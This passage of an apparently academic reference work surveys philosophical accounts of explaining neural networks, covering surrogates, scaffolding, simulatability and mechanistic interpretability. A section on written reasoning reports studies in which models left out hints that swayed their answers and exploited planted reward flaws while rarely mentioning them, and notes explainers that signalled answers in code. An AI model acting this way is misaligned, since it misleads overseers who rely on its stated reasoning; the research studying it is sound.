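Lawler and Sullivan's verdict on the bees depends on where they draw the boundary of the model's core. If the false assumptions only mark what is irrelevant, as Strevens thinks, the claim about efficiency might be the whole core, and the model would be the explanation after all. But this would not help anyone who thinks that explanations can be false, because the core would then be true. A more serious objection is that the core of the explanation includes the idealizations too. Lawler and Sullivan can only reply that the answer about the bees seems complete without the idealizations.

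Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, make a similar distinction for explainable AI. They hold that the outputs of methods such as LIME are not typically explanations, but can help researchers find explanations as part of a wider investigation. They focus mainly on explaining phenomena in the world, but the distinction applies equally well to explaining a network.

### Understanding from a model that does not explain

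Rohwer and Rice's framework separates two relations between a model and an explanation. In the metaphysical relation, the model is an explanation or part of one. Suppose a simple causal model consists of three claims: someone threw a cannonball at a window, cannonballs break windows unless something interferes, and nothing interfered. The model is then an explanation of the broken window. If natural selection and other factors shaped a trait, a model that covers only the effect of natural selection is a partial explanation of the trait.

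In the epistemological relation, the model gives someone understanding that helps in the search for an explanation, even if the explanation includes none of the model's content. One example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which uses coins of two types on a checkerboard. Each coin moves if fewer than about 30 percent of its neighbours are of its own type, and the board usually ends up segregated. The model showed that segregation could arise from preferences much milder than the explicitly racist ones many people had assumed it required. Another example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, whatever the other does. Biologists use it to represent the puzzle of how self-sacrifice could evolve. Groups of altruists score higher than groups of selfish players, which suggests looking for an answer in competition between groups.

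This relation is broader than Lawler and Sullivan's model-induced explanation, which requires the results of using the model to be part of the answer. The relation also holds when a model only suggests what sort of explanation to look for.

Rohwer and Rice present their examples as evidence against Strevens and others who hold that people understand a phenomenon only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. The evidence is weaker than Rohwer and Rice suggest. Schelling's readers learned how a city could become segregated, but they may not have understood why any actual city did. Strevens could therefore accept that they had learned something important and deny that they understood segregation in a particular city, such as Chicago.

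The same gap exists for networks. An engineer who has only the surrogate 2x − y knows a possible mechanism, one that Network A has and Network B lacks. To find out whether the network actually works that way, the engineer must look inside it.

### Interpretation as a step between explanations

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) hold that the full list of a network's weights already explains its output, so they don't need a scaffold to supply a missing explanation. In their view, people still lack an explanation they can understand. They define interpretation as something one does to an explanation to produce a more understandable one.

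"Scaffolding Explanations of Deep Neural Networks" describes an explanation as having an explanandum, an explanans and a process that connects the two, such as a deduction. It classifies interpretations using three pairs of terms.

- **Total or partial.** A total interpretation changes all three parts. Suppose an explanation of how a network rates breast scans mentions a variable v throughout, and a researcher finds that v stands for tissue that looks white on the scan. Replacing v with its meaning everywhere is a total interpretation. A partial one leaves something unchanged, as when someone finds a shorter proof of the same conclusion from the same premises.
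- **Global or local.** An explanation is local relative to another if it covers only some of the cases that the other covers. If a network has learned to output the absolute value |x| of any number x, the rule "the output equals the input" is a local explanation that covers positive numbers. It is simpler than the original, and it is exact.
- **Approximative or isomorphic.** An approximative interpretation replaces the original with something similar, for example a function whose outputs differ little from the network's. An isomorphic one keeps the structure and puts it in more familiar terms, like a translation into a language the reader knows.

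A decision tree that imitates the bank's network on all applications is global and approximative. It is probably also total, because it strictly explains its own decisions, which are not always the network's. Erasmus and colleagues note that a tree can approximate a network as closely as anyone likes, but that close copies of useful networks tend to be very large. Engineers can limit the tree's size to keep it readable, but it then loses some accuracy.

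They also suggest that a tree with near-perfect accuracy has, in a way, gone from approximating the network to being isomorphic to it. This is true only of the function the network computes, since a tree that perfectly matched the outputs of both Network A and its six-unit copy might not share the internal structure of either.

A heat map, or saliency map, is local because it covers a single classification, and approximative because it usually estimates the effect of each pixel. The categories Erasmus and colleagues use show that a heat map and a tree simplify differently. The map leaves out every other photograph, while the tree covers every application but gets some wrong.

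Páez argues that interpreting a network with a tree doesn't produce an explanation by Erasmus and colleagues' own standard, because they require explanations to be true and a surrogate is never wholly true of the network it imitates. The objection is sound if the tree is meant to describe what the network does on every application. A more modest claim, such as "the network agrees with this tree on 95 percent of last year's applications", can be true, just as "the water is deep enough" can be true when "the water is infinitely deep" is false. But that claim doesn't explain any particular refusal, since the tree and the network may have used different features.

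Another objection is that interpretation may have no explanation to start from. In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya applies Philip Kitcher's view that explaining means deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument, as Newton's laws let us do for planets, tides and projectiles. A network that rates breast scans has a huge number of weights, which together yield conclusions only about breast scans. On Kitcher's view, then, the list of weights does not explain the network's outputs. If that is right, a scaffold would have to help people find an explanation.

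Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a derivation that unifies little is still an explanation, though a poor one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that unifying is what makes a derivation explanatory. They add that methods of interpretation do unify, since engineers can fit decision trees to many different networks. But this is a point about the method, and the trees it produces for different networks may have nothing in common.

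### Taking the scaffold away

These accounts suggest a simple test, which is this reference's own. The test is whether, once the scaffold is taken away, what the person believes about the network is true and answers the question they asked.

Suppose one of the students who saw LIME's explanations of the husky and wolf classifier wants to know how the classifier tells the two animals apart. From the highlighted patches, she guesses that it treats snow as a sign of a wolf. She takes 50 new photographs, puts grass behind the wolves and snow behind the huskies, and finds that nearly all the labels switch. She no longer needs LIME, because her belief is true, it answers her question, and she has evidence for it that does not come from LIME's surrogate models.

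Her explanation also goes beyond anything in the surrogates, which only gave weights to patches of ten photographs. She supplied the idea of snow and the generalization to new photographs herself. The explanation is therefore model-induced, if LIME was decisive in leading her to it. LIME would not have been decisive for some of the real students, because they mentioned snow before they saw any highlighted patches.

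Researchers can confirm such a hypothesis without a surrogate. Boge and Mosig describe experiments on networks that particle physicists trained to separate signals from background data. Adding certain physical quantities to the training data hardly improved performance, but removing all information about them ruined it. The networks had evidently learned to extract the quantities on their own. This shows what information the networks used, but not how they extracted or stored it.

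Maya's bank told her that her savings were too low. The rule seemed to make sense of the refusal, and she may have felt that she understood why she was refused. Without the rule, she is left with a false belief about why the network refused her. Rohwer and Rice give a similar example of a person who thinks faulty wiring burned down a house when the cause was arson. The person may have good reasons for this belief and see how the supposed facts fit together, but has only the feeling of understanding.

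A true belief can also fail the test. Someone who studied Rudin's nearly identical maps for the husky and the flute could be right about which pixels mattered and still not know why the network answered "husky". Such problems may be widespread, since Sullivan (2024) finds in *SIDEs* that leading feature-attribution methods and counterfactual explanations fall short as idealizations.

The absolute-value network illustrates a third outcome. One way to build it is

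N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

which gives 3 + 0 = 3 for an input of 3 and 0 + 3 = 3 for an input of −3. A user who has tried only positive numbers asks why the output rose from 3 to 4 when she raised the input from 3 to 4. An engineer gives her the surrogate f(x) = x and says that it holds for positive inputs. If she loses the piece of paper with the formula on it, she will still believe that the output equals the input for positive numbers, which is true and answers her question. But that belief is the content of the surrogate, so here the scaffold itself is the explanation.

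By the Core definition, this is a model explanation, unlike any of Lawler and Sullivan's scientific cases. The bee model's result depends on its false assumptions, but a surrogate that is exact over a stated range has no falsehoods to remove. But it explains only the network's outputs in that range. To understand how the network turns −3 into 3, the user needs to know about the second unit, which the formula f(x) = x leaves out.

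The student with the wolves and the user with the formula both pass the test, so passing it does not show whether a scaffold was an explanation or led to one. Finding out requires comparing what the person believes with what the scaffold contains.

The test also requires a way to check beliefs against the network, which is one reason Boge and Mosig want the outputs of explanation methods to be testable. A belief can also be true by luck. If a tree fitted to only 40 applications put the applicant's address at the top by chance, an auditor who trusted it would be right about the network for a bad reason. Rohwer and Rice avoid this problem by requiring the beliefs that make up understanding to be justified as well as true. Whether they are justified depends partly on how good the scaffold was.

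### Relying on a scaffold that stays

Tanesini (2022), in *Scaffolding Knowledge*, argues that philosophers should assess aids to knowledge as well as the beliefs people form with them. She uses "scaffold" broadly, for objects, arrangements and social practices that make it easier to know things. A queue, for example, lets a shopkeeper see who arrived first without watching the door or remembering faces. Learners discard some scaffolds, but others are permanent.

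Someone who multiplies two large numbers on a calculator can know the answer just as well as someone who does it in their head. But the achievement belongs largely to the people who developed calculators over many generations, since the user only has to press the right keys and read the screen. Without the calculator, the user could not do the next multiplication.

A loan officer who looks up every case in the bank's decision tree is in a similar position and would probably fail the removal test. But if the tree is reliable, the officer can still know what the network will decide each time. A permanent aid can therefore provide knowledge without the understanding that the removal test measures.

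Whether an aid provides knowledge depends on more than the aid itself. A queue shows who arrived first only if nobody pushes in. Similarly, a tree that matched the network well in the past may match it poorly after dataset shift.

An aid can also change the thing people use it to study. Tanesini suggests that harsh cross-examination may discourage victims of sexual crimes from reporting them, so a system meant to establish the truth about crimes could keep some of them hidden. Counting wrong verdicts would not reveal this, since the unreported cases never reach a court. Similarly, if the bank published its tree, applicants might rearrange their finances to meet its criteria, and the tree might then match the network less often than before.

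Tanesini also worries about whether people can still check the aids they depend on. Her example is Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook because he cannot remember them. He has no independent way to check the notebook. She argues that people become less able to verify technology as they hand more of their thinking over to it, and that those who depend on inscrutable systems trained on large amounts of data are partly in Otto's position.

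In that remark, the aid is an automated system that people rely on to learn about the world, whereas here people want to understand the network itself, and the aid is a tree or a heat map. Tanesini does not discuss aids of that kind, so applying her questions to them extends her work.

Unlike Otto, the loan officer has a second source and can check the tree by running the network on the same application. Maya has no access to the network, so she must trust the bank's explanation as Otto trusts his notebook. The bank could change that by letting her submit altered versions of her application and see what the network decides.

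## Explaining in steps

Maya would learn more from submitting altered applications if someone helped her decide which details to change. A decision tree or heat map looks the same to everyone, but a teacher can see what a learner gets wrong and choose the next step accordingly. In psychology, "scaffolding" originally meant this kind of tailored help.

### Help that goes away

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, studied how a tutor taught children aged three to five to build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. They used the term "scaffolding" for help that lets a child reach a goal "beyond his unassisted efforts". According to *Permanent Scaffolding of Social Expertise*, the tutor let the children set the pace as far as possible and gave instruction only at particular stages, adjusting it to each child's skill.

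According to the summary in *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)*, a tutor scaffolds by getting the child interested, simplifying the task, keeping the child working towards the goal, pointing out where the child's attempt differs from a correct one, limiting frustration, and demonstrating how to do the task.

An adult could learn about a small network in the same way. Network A, from the discussion of surrogates, computes

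A(x, y) = ReLU(2x − y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 3).

A tutor might simplify the task by fixing y at 1. The learner sees that the output is 1 when x is 1 and 3 when x is 2, and predicts 5 when x is 3. The network outputs 3. The tutor points out that once x passes 2, the second unit switches on and cancels any further rise from the first. The learner then correctly predicts 3 for x = 4, so the tutor lets y vary too and stops writing out what each unit does. When the learner can work out alone that A(2, 2) is 0, she passes the removal test.

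Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, argues that the withdrawal of help, which later researchers named "fading", is essential to scaffolding. Pea calls support that never fades "distributed intelligence". The loan officer who looks up every case in the bank's tree would be an example. Pea's definition of scaffolding is stricter than the one used here, which requires only that people could in principle take the aid away.

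A tutor must also keep checking what the learner can do. Pea complains that much educational software doesn't do this and leaves students to choose their own help, but a student who doesn't know how to tackle a problem may not know which help to choose either. LIME has the same limitation. It highlights the same patches for a beginner and an expert, and it doesn't reduce its help as the user improves.

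Pea also worries that students merely "parrot" the forms of reasoning that a tool makes them use. They would then be like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his owner. Researchers have to test students without the tool to find out whether they have learned the reasoning itself.

The evidence for fitting help to what the learner does is weaker than its popularity suggests. In 1978 David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton tested the rule of giving more help after a failure and less after a success. Children taught by this rule did far better than children taught in three other ways, but each group had only eight children.

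In *What it takes to tutor* (2025), a team led by Nienke Smit repeated the experiment with preregistered hypotheses and analysis. Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* reports that the team tested 285 children at 26 locations, and that those taught by the rule did no better than those given a demonstration, verbal instructions, or alternating minimal and maximal help. Tutors followed the rule about 69 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent in 1978, so careless tutoring does not explain the different result. The three comparison groups did about as well as their counterparts in 1978. Only the eight children taught by the rule in 1978 stood out, because they had attempted the task far more often, and they may have been unusually keen.

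The replication tested one mechanical rule on very young children, and Smit suspects that their limited attention contributed to the result. Adults may still benefit from explanations fitted to them, but given this result, anyone who claims a benefit for an adaptive explanation of a network should compare it with a plain demonstration.

### Explaining as a conversation

In *Explanation as a Social Practice*, Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2021) brought scaffolding into explainable AI. They object to three habits in the field. Researchers often treat an explanation as complete once it accurately describes a system's internals, regardless of who receives it. When researchers do adapt explanations to people, they tend to rely on fixed traits such as job or expertise and neglect how a person's understanding changes during the explanation. Researchers also assume that everyone knows at the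 start what needs explaining.

If a deep-learning system recommends an unusual combination of training courses to a job seeker, that person may want reasons so they can challenge the recommendation, or may want to know what to do next. After learning something about the recommended field, the same person may have different questions. Rohlfing and colleagues therefore describe explaining as something that two people, or a person and a machine, do together. They call the two parties the explainer and the explainee.

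The explainer monitors the explainee for signs of understanding or confusion and scaffolds by adjusting the help in response. There is good evidence that monitoring matters in cooperative tasks generally. In one experiment that Rohlfing and colleagues cite, pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. The explainee contributes too, because a puzzled look or a follow-up question helps the explainer find the next step.

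Their formal model describes what the explainer keeps track of at each moment t:

- C_EE[t] is the explainee's actual understanding of the thing explained.
- M_ER(C_EE[t]) is the explainer's estimate of that understanding. The explainer has to infer it from what the explainee says and does.
- G_ER[t] is what the explainer currently wants the explainee to understand.

The explainer acts on the difference between the last two:

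Δ(G_ER[t], M_ER(C_EE[t])).

When the learner predicted that Network A would output 5, the tutor could infer that she understood the first unit but not the second, so the tutor explained the second unit next. The goal can change too. If the learner says she only wants to know whether there is any point in raising x above 2, the tutor can say there isn't, as long as y stays at 1, and stop there.

Rohlfing and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves the hardest parts open. They do not say how an explainer should estimate someone's understanding or measure the difference, and they note a lack of findings about which kinds of scaffolding people use in explanatory conversations. Machines may have an advantage in estimating understanding. In another study they cite, students asked more questions when learning with a robot than with a human teacher, and each question gives the explainer information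 about what the student understands.

When the topic is a deep network, a more serious gap is that the formula doesn't refer to the network. The explainer compares the explainee's understanding with a goal that comes from the explainer's own understanding. This works for a tutor who knows how to build the pyramid. But a bank employee might wrongly believe that the network refuses people with low savings. The employee could clear up each of Maya's confusions and bring the difference down to zero, and both of them would still be wrong about why the network refused her. Conversation can only pass on what the explainer knows or what the two can find out together, so they would also need to try altered applications on the network.

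### Knowing that and knowing how

How much a person needs to understand depends on what they want to do. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023), a paper from the same research programme, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues distinguish two types of understanding. Comprehension is knowing that something is so, and people can usually put it into words. Enabledness is knowing how to do something. Both can range from shallow to deep.

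One of their examples is a short program that prints a song about 99 bottles on a wall, using a loop that counts down to zero. Someone with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song. Someone with deep comprehension sees how the falling count stops the loop, and may notice that the program will print "1 bottles". With shallow enabledness, a person could make the song start at 77, and with deep enabledness, they could rewrite the program to fix the grammar.

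A person can have one type of understanding without the other. Native speakers of English know when to say "I am eating" and when to say "I eat", but many cannot explain the choice. A person can also know a great deal about spinning wheels and fibres but be unable to spin a usable thread. Buschmeier and colleagues think that extreme cases are rare because each type usually helps the other develop. They regard deep understanding of both types as a condition for agency, the ability to control and adapt one's surroundings.

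The same split could occur with the bank's network. A loan officer who has seen thousands of its decisions might predict new ones well but be unable to say what they depend on. An engineer might know its architecture in detail and still be unable to tell Maya what to change. Buschmeier and colleagues suggest testing for both types by giving people a task and then asking how or why they did what they did. People who succeed at the task but cannot explain how or why they did it probably have only shallow comprehension.

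Neither type of understanding guarantees truth. Buschmeier and colleagues treat understanding as a kind of knowledge, but they use "knowledge" loosely enough to include the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. They also allow that an explanation can leave someone with a false picture at a very deep level. Anyone who holds that understanding is factive, meaning that it requires truth, would deny that such a person understands.

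### Learning to Scaffold as an algorithm

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a network's outputs after seeing explanations of it. It mainly tests knowing how, and it is popular because it yields a number. *Learning to Scaffold*, the work on teacher and student networks described at the start, uses this number to choose the explanations.

The method has a teacher T, whose weights never change, a student S, and two explainers. E_T produces the teacher's explanations and E_S produces the student's. Fernandes and colleagues define two problems, one nested inside the other.

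In the inner problem, the student and its explainer learn by minimizing, on average over the training inputs,

L_sim(S(x), T(x)) + β · L_expl(E_S(x), E_T(x)).

The two terms measure how far the student's outputs and explanations are from the teacher's, and β sets the weight given to the explanations.

In the outer problem, the teacher's explainer learns by minimizing, on average over other inputs,

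L_sim(S*(x), T(x)),

where S* is the student that results from training with that explainer. There is no second term because the student no longer gets explanations, which is the nearest thing in the algorithm to fading.

Training a new student from scratch for every small change in the explainer would take far too long, so Fernandes and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. The student takes one training step, using the current explanations.
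2. The program calculates a further trial step for the student, and works out how a small change in the explainer would have altered the result.
3. It adjusts the explainer in the direction that would have reduced the student's errors on the other inputs, then throws the trial step away.
4. It repeats the process with the same student.

The teachers are transformers, networks that contain many "attention heads". Each head spreads a fixed amount of weight over the parts of the input, such as the words in a review. The explainer takes a weighted combination of the heads and learns only how much each head should count. For the film reviews there are 48 heads, so the explainer has 48 numbers to adjust, and it sets many of them to zero.

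Fernandes and colleagues tried this on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, sorting photographs into 100 classes, and rating machine translations. They compared the tuned explanations with five untuned kinds, such as Integrated Gradients and a plain average of the heads. The table gives the median result from five students. For reviews and photographs, the result is the percentage of new inputs on which student and teacher agreed, and for translations it is the correlation between their ratings.

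| Task and number of training examples | No explanations | Best untuned explanations | Tuned explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 500 | 81.7 | 84.8 | 91.5 |
| Film reviews, 2,000 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| Photographs, 2,250 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 83.1 |
| Photographs, 9,000 | 85.2 | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| Translations, 2,100 | 0.746 | 0.812 | 0.816 |
| Translations, 8,400 | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.856 |

Tuning the explanations helped a lot on film reviews, where students with tuned explanations and 500 reviews did as well as students with the best untuned explanations and 2,000 reviews. On photographs, tuned explanations were barely better than the best untuned method. On the largest set of translations, an untuned gradient method did better, which Fernandes and colleagues attribute to chance in the choice of examples.

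Some explanations made the students perform worse. With 2,100 translations, students given Integrated Gradients explanations reached a correlation of only 0.669, lower than students given no explanations. This may be due as much to how the students were trained as to Integrated Gradients. Every student had to match the teacher's explanations using its own attention heads, which probably makes explanations built from attention easier to copy.

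People have no attention heads to adjust, so these explanations may not teach them, and the user study did not test whether they would. Three volunteers saw photographs with four kinds of explanation and ranked the explanations by how closely each matched the way they would explain a similar decision. The tuned explanations were rated clearly highest at 4.3, compared with 0.7 for the plain average of the heads and about −2 or lower for two gradient methods. But the volunteers judged only plausibility and were not asked to predict what the network would do. If a network relied on snow to recognize wolves, a map highlighting the wolf would seem more plausible than an accurate map highlighting the snow.

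### What a good score shows

A student can predict a network well without knowing what its outputs depend on. Maya's savings rule matched the bank's network on 95 of 100 applications. It missed two northerners with savings of 1,000 or more and three people from elsewhere with less. A student who thinks that address matters would make the same predictions as Maya on the other 95 applications and would also get these five right.

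A researcher who wants to use simulatability to identify causes should therefore test people on cases that separate the likely causes, and create such cases if too few occur naturally. *Learning to Scaffold* measures agreement on ordinary held-out inputs, which is weaker evidence. Even a perfect score would not establish how the network computes its outputs, as the example of Network A and its six-unit copy showed.

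Scores can also rise without any gain in understanding. In some earlier work, the student saw the explanation while making its prediction. Fernandes and colleagues report that explainers trained this way sometimes learned to signal the answer in code, such as by selecting only punctuation marks or very common words. For instance, an explainer could highlight commas whenever the network judged a review positive. The student would then score very well, but the explanations would not show why the network judged the review positive. Removing the explanations before the test prevents this. Fernandes and colleagues still warn against judging explanations by simulatability alone, especially where the judgement could affect society.

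Later work applied the idea to explanations in words. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether a language model's explanation of one answer lets people predict its answers to related questions. If a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the second answer is correct. The explanations often failed this test, and more plausible explanations did no better. This kind of test comes closer to separating causes, because it changes the input in ways the explanation suggests.

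### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Asked for 27 × 14, a model may write that 27 × 10 is 270, that 27 × 4 is 108, and that the total is 378. This looks like an ideal explanation in steps, because each line is short and a reader can check it before going on to the next.

However, the step-by-step text does not fit neatly into the definition of a scaffold. People can remove a surrogate without affecting the network, but a language model uses its earlier words as input when it produces later ones, so removing them may change the answer. The text can be part of the computation as well as an aid to the reader, but this may be true of some answers and not others. A model that has effectively computed 378 before writing the steps might still produce the same three lines.

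One way to test whether the model uses its written reasoning is to change it. If a researcher changes 108 to 118 and the model then answers 388, it was using that line. If it still answers 378, the answer came from somewhere else, or the model corrected the error. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted errors, and found that how much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely from task to task.

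A model can use everything it writes and still leave out something that influenced its answer. To test for this, researchers plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Claude's reasoning was on average longer when it left the hint out, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

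The researchers also rewarded a model for correct answers on hard tasks, hoping it would rely more on its written reasoning. The rate at which it acknowledged hints rose at first, then levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another. In another experiment, they trained models in settings where a planted flaw let the models earn reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 percent of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

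These hints were easy to use, and a model can copy an answer without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, the research organization METR (2025) made the hints harder, so that the models had to work through them in writing to benefit. The written reasoning then almost always showed that the models had used the hint. Written steps therefore seem more trustworthy when a model needs them to solve a problem, such as a long calculation, than when it can act on a preference without writing anything down.

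Planted hints may also be unlike what users normally type. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether A is bigger than B and whether B is bigger than A. Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a sensible-looking argument each time. The researchers counted only pairs where the pattern was systematic, which suggests that a leaning towards yes or no had decided the answer and the argument came afterwards. They found this in 13 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

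Claude 3.7 Sonnet thus looks very unfaithful in one experiment and almost perfectly faithful in the other. The results are compatible because the first experiment counts how often a model leaves out an influence that researchers know was there, while the second catches only influences strong enough to make the model contradict itself. A model might have no bias towards yes or no and still defer to professors without mentioning it. A model therefore has no single rate of faithfulness, and the rates measured here may not hold for current models, since all of the tested ones are now several generations old.

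If the written steps for 27 × 14 are correct, they justify the answer however the model reached it. They are weaker evidence about why the model gave that answer. Suppose a language model refused Maya's application and wrote three careful paragraphs about her savings. The paragraphs might all be true, and the model might still have refused her because of her address. The bank could again test this by changing the address, but it would need several runs because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Researchers can also look for evidence inside the model.

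### Does the audience change the explanation?

Durán would resist much of this focus on learners and conversations. *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* separates the structure of an explanation from its pragmatics. The structure consists of what is being explained (the explanandum), what explains it (the explanans) and the relation that makes one explain the other. The pragmatics concern who receives the explanation and in what circumstances. Fitting an explanation to an audience belongs to the pragmatics, so on this view it cannot turn a non-explanation into an explanation. Even if the bank gave Maya its savings rule in simpler words, in her first language and with a diagram, the rule would still not explain the refusal.

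Rohlfing and colleagues' account suggests an answer to Durán, though they did not write it as a reply. The explanandum is part of the structure, and they hold that the two parties often settle it only during the conversation. Maya may begin by asking why the network refused her, realize that she mainly wants a loan, and end by asking which change to her application would get her one. These are different explananda. "You live in the north" answers the first question but helps little with the second if she cannot move. So the audience does affect the structure, at least by influencing which question the explanation has to answer.

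Rohlfing and colleagues make a similar point about cars. A full account of a car's mechanics could be correct, but someone learning to drive needs only the parts relevant to driving. Those parts depend on the purpose of the car and of the learner, so they can't be identified from details about the engine alone.

Durán could accept all this and keep the main objection. Even if Maya and the bank agree on what to explain, their answer can still be wrong. If she asks why the network refused her, the savings rule is the wrong answer.

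The dialogue view would conflict with Durán only if it held that the two parties also decide what counts as a correct answer. Rohlfing and colleagues say that people construct the explanans together as well as the explanandum. If this means that they decide together how to word the answer and how much of it to include, Durán has no reason to object. If it means that whatever satisfies both of them is an explanation, then the sincere bank employee has explained the refusal to Maya, even though the answer is wrong and the network will still refuse her the loan after she has saved more.

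## Explanations that open the network

To find the right answer for Maya, the bank could look inside its network. An engineer with access to the weights could search for units that respond to an applicant's address, follow their connections to the output, and switch them off to see whether the network accepts Maya. The result would be a mechanistic explanation because it would cite the network's parts and what they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such explanations.

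Opening a network to explain it seems to be the opposite of building a scaffold, since it means studying the network itself. But designers already have complete access to their networks' mechanisms and still call the networks inexplicable. AI3SD's *Neural Networks and Explanatory Opacity*, the announcement of a talk, presents this as a puzzle, because people in neuroscience often take an explanation to be the mechanism behind a phenomenon.

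Kästner and Crook offer a solution to the puzzle in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. Like Boge, they define opacity by the epistemically relevant elements that a person doesn't know. They take these elements to be robust patterns that produce the network's behaviour and matter for what someone wants to know. A single weight is rarely such a pattern, so a person can have all the weights without knowing any of the patterns.

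Philosophers are still working out what opacity is, the subject of Raleigh and Knoks's *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (2025). In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard distinguishes inference-opacity, which concerns how a trained network gets from input to output, from training-opacity, which concerns how training produced the network. He argues that each stems from only one of five common properties of deep networks. Mechanistic explanations mostly address inference-opacity.

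### Taking a network apart

Kästner and Crook describe the usual approach to explaining networks as "divide and conquer". Researchers build a separate method for each type of question, such as LIME for the features behind a single prediction, but together the answers don't explain how the network works as a whole.

Their example is CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text from the internet. Researchers fooled it by sticking a paper label reading "phone" on an apple. A heat map might show that the label mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it rather than the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the network found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict. Testing a few more labelled objects would also have made similar mistakes predictable, but only after someone had thought of trying labels.

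Kästner and Crook want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, using three activities. Decomposition divides what the system does into smaller tasks. Localization assigns each task to a part. Recomposition rebuilds the system from what researchers have learned. For a heart, the tasks might be filling, squeezing and preventing backflow, the parts are the chambers and valves, and the recomposition is a working model.

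Chris Olah and colleagues did all three with InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They generated pictures that activated each neuron as strongly as possible, and used these pictures to sort the neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families, such as detectors of lines and of curves. They then traced the connections of the curve detectors back to the input. Neurons that respond to small stripes feed neurons that respond to lines and rough curves, and these feed the curve detectors.

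The curve detectors might instead have been responding to a few familiar curved objects. To rule this out, the team tested them on artificial images, and they responded to curves of any colour, filled or unfilled. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same plan, and its curve detectors responded much as the originals did. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but a few English sentences can describe what it does.

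Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, takes the close match as a sign that the team had decomposed the circuit correctly. By itself, the match shows only that the proposed mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour, because two networks can respond alike and work differently, as Network A and its six-unit copy do. It is better evidence for the explanation that the team derived the plan from InceptionV1's own connections. An engineer who wants further evidence can switch off part of the original network and check whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

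Some philosophers doubt that networks are mechanisms. Strict mechanists want an explanation to include every causally relevant part, but a network is a set of calculations that could run on many kinds of chip, and describing its layers leaves the chip out. Rabiza replies that such descriptions are "mechanism sketches", which omit physical details on purpose and still explain the computation. This reply also weakens Páez's objection that nobody could match the chips' physical workings to the steps of the calculation, because explaining the calculation doesn't require this.

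The size of networks is a more practical worry. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, and nobody could inspect them one at a time. Kästner and Crook answer that researchers look for patterns, which can involve many weights and recur throughout a network. They are also more hopeful about networks than about brains, because researchers can perform any experiment on a network exactly and see all its effects. They concede that the work is slow and expensive and may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high.

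### How a small network adds

The best-known complete example is several years old and concerns a tiny network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. In their task the count started again at 113, so the answer to 100 + 50 was 150 − 113 = 37.

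Nobody told the network how to add. It received pairs of numbers as arbitrary symbols, and its training data contained 30 percent of the possible pairs. From its weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out that it places numbers on circles and adds by rotating:

1. It turns each number a into cos(w·a) and sin(w·a), the coordinates of a point on a circle. It does this at several frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes.
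2. Its attention heads and a layer of 512 ReLU units combine the points for a and b into the point for a + b, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1, the highest possible value, when c is the right answer.
4. It adds up these values across the frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

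The network uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 14, the number 100 corresponds to 1,400/113 turns, or 44/113 after dropping whole turns, and 50 corresponds to 22/113. These add up to 66/113 of a turn, the same position as 37.

One frequency would not be enough, because the wrong answer 45 falls at 65/113 and scores 0.998, while 37 scores 1. At k = 35, however, 45 is almost opposite 37 on the circle and scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 totals 5 and 45 totals about 1.4.

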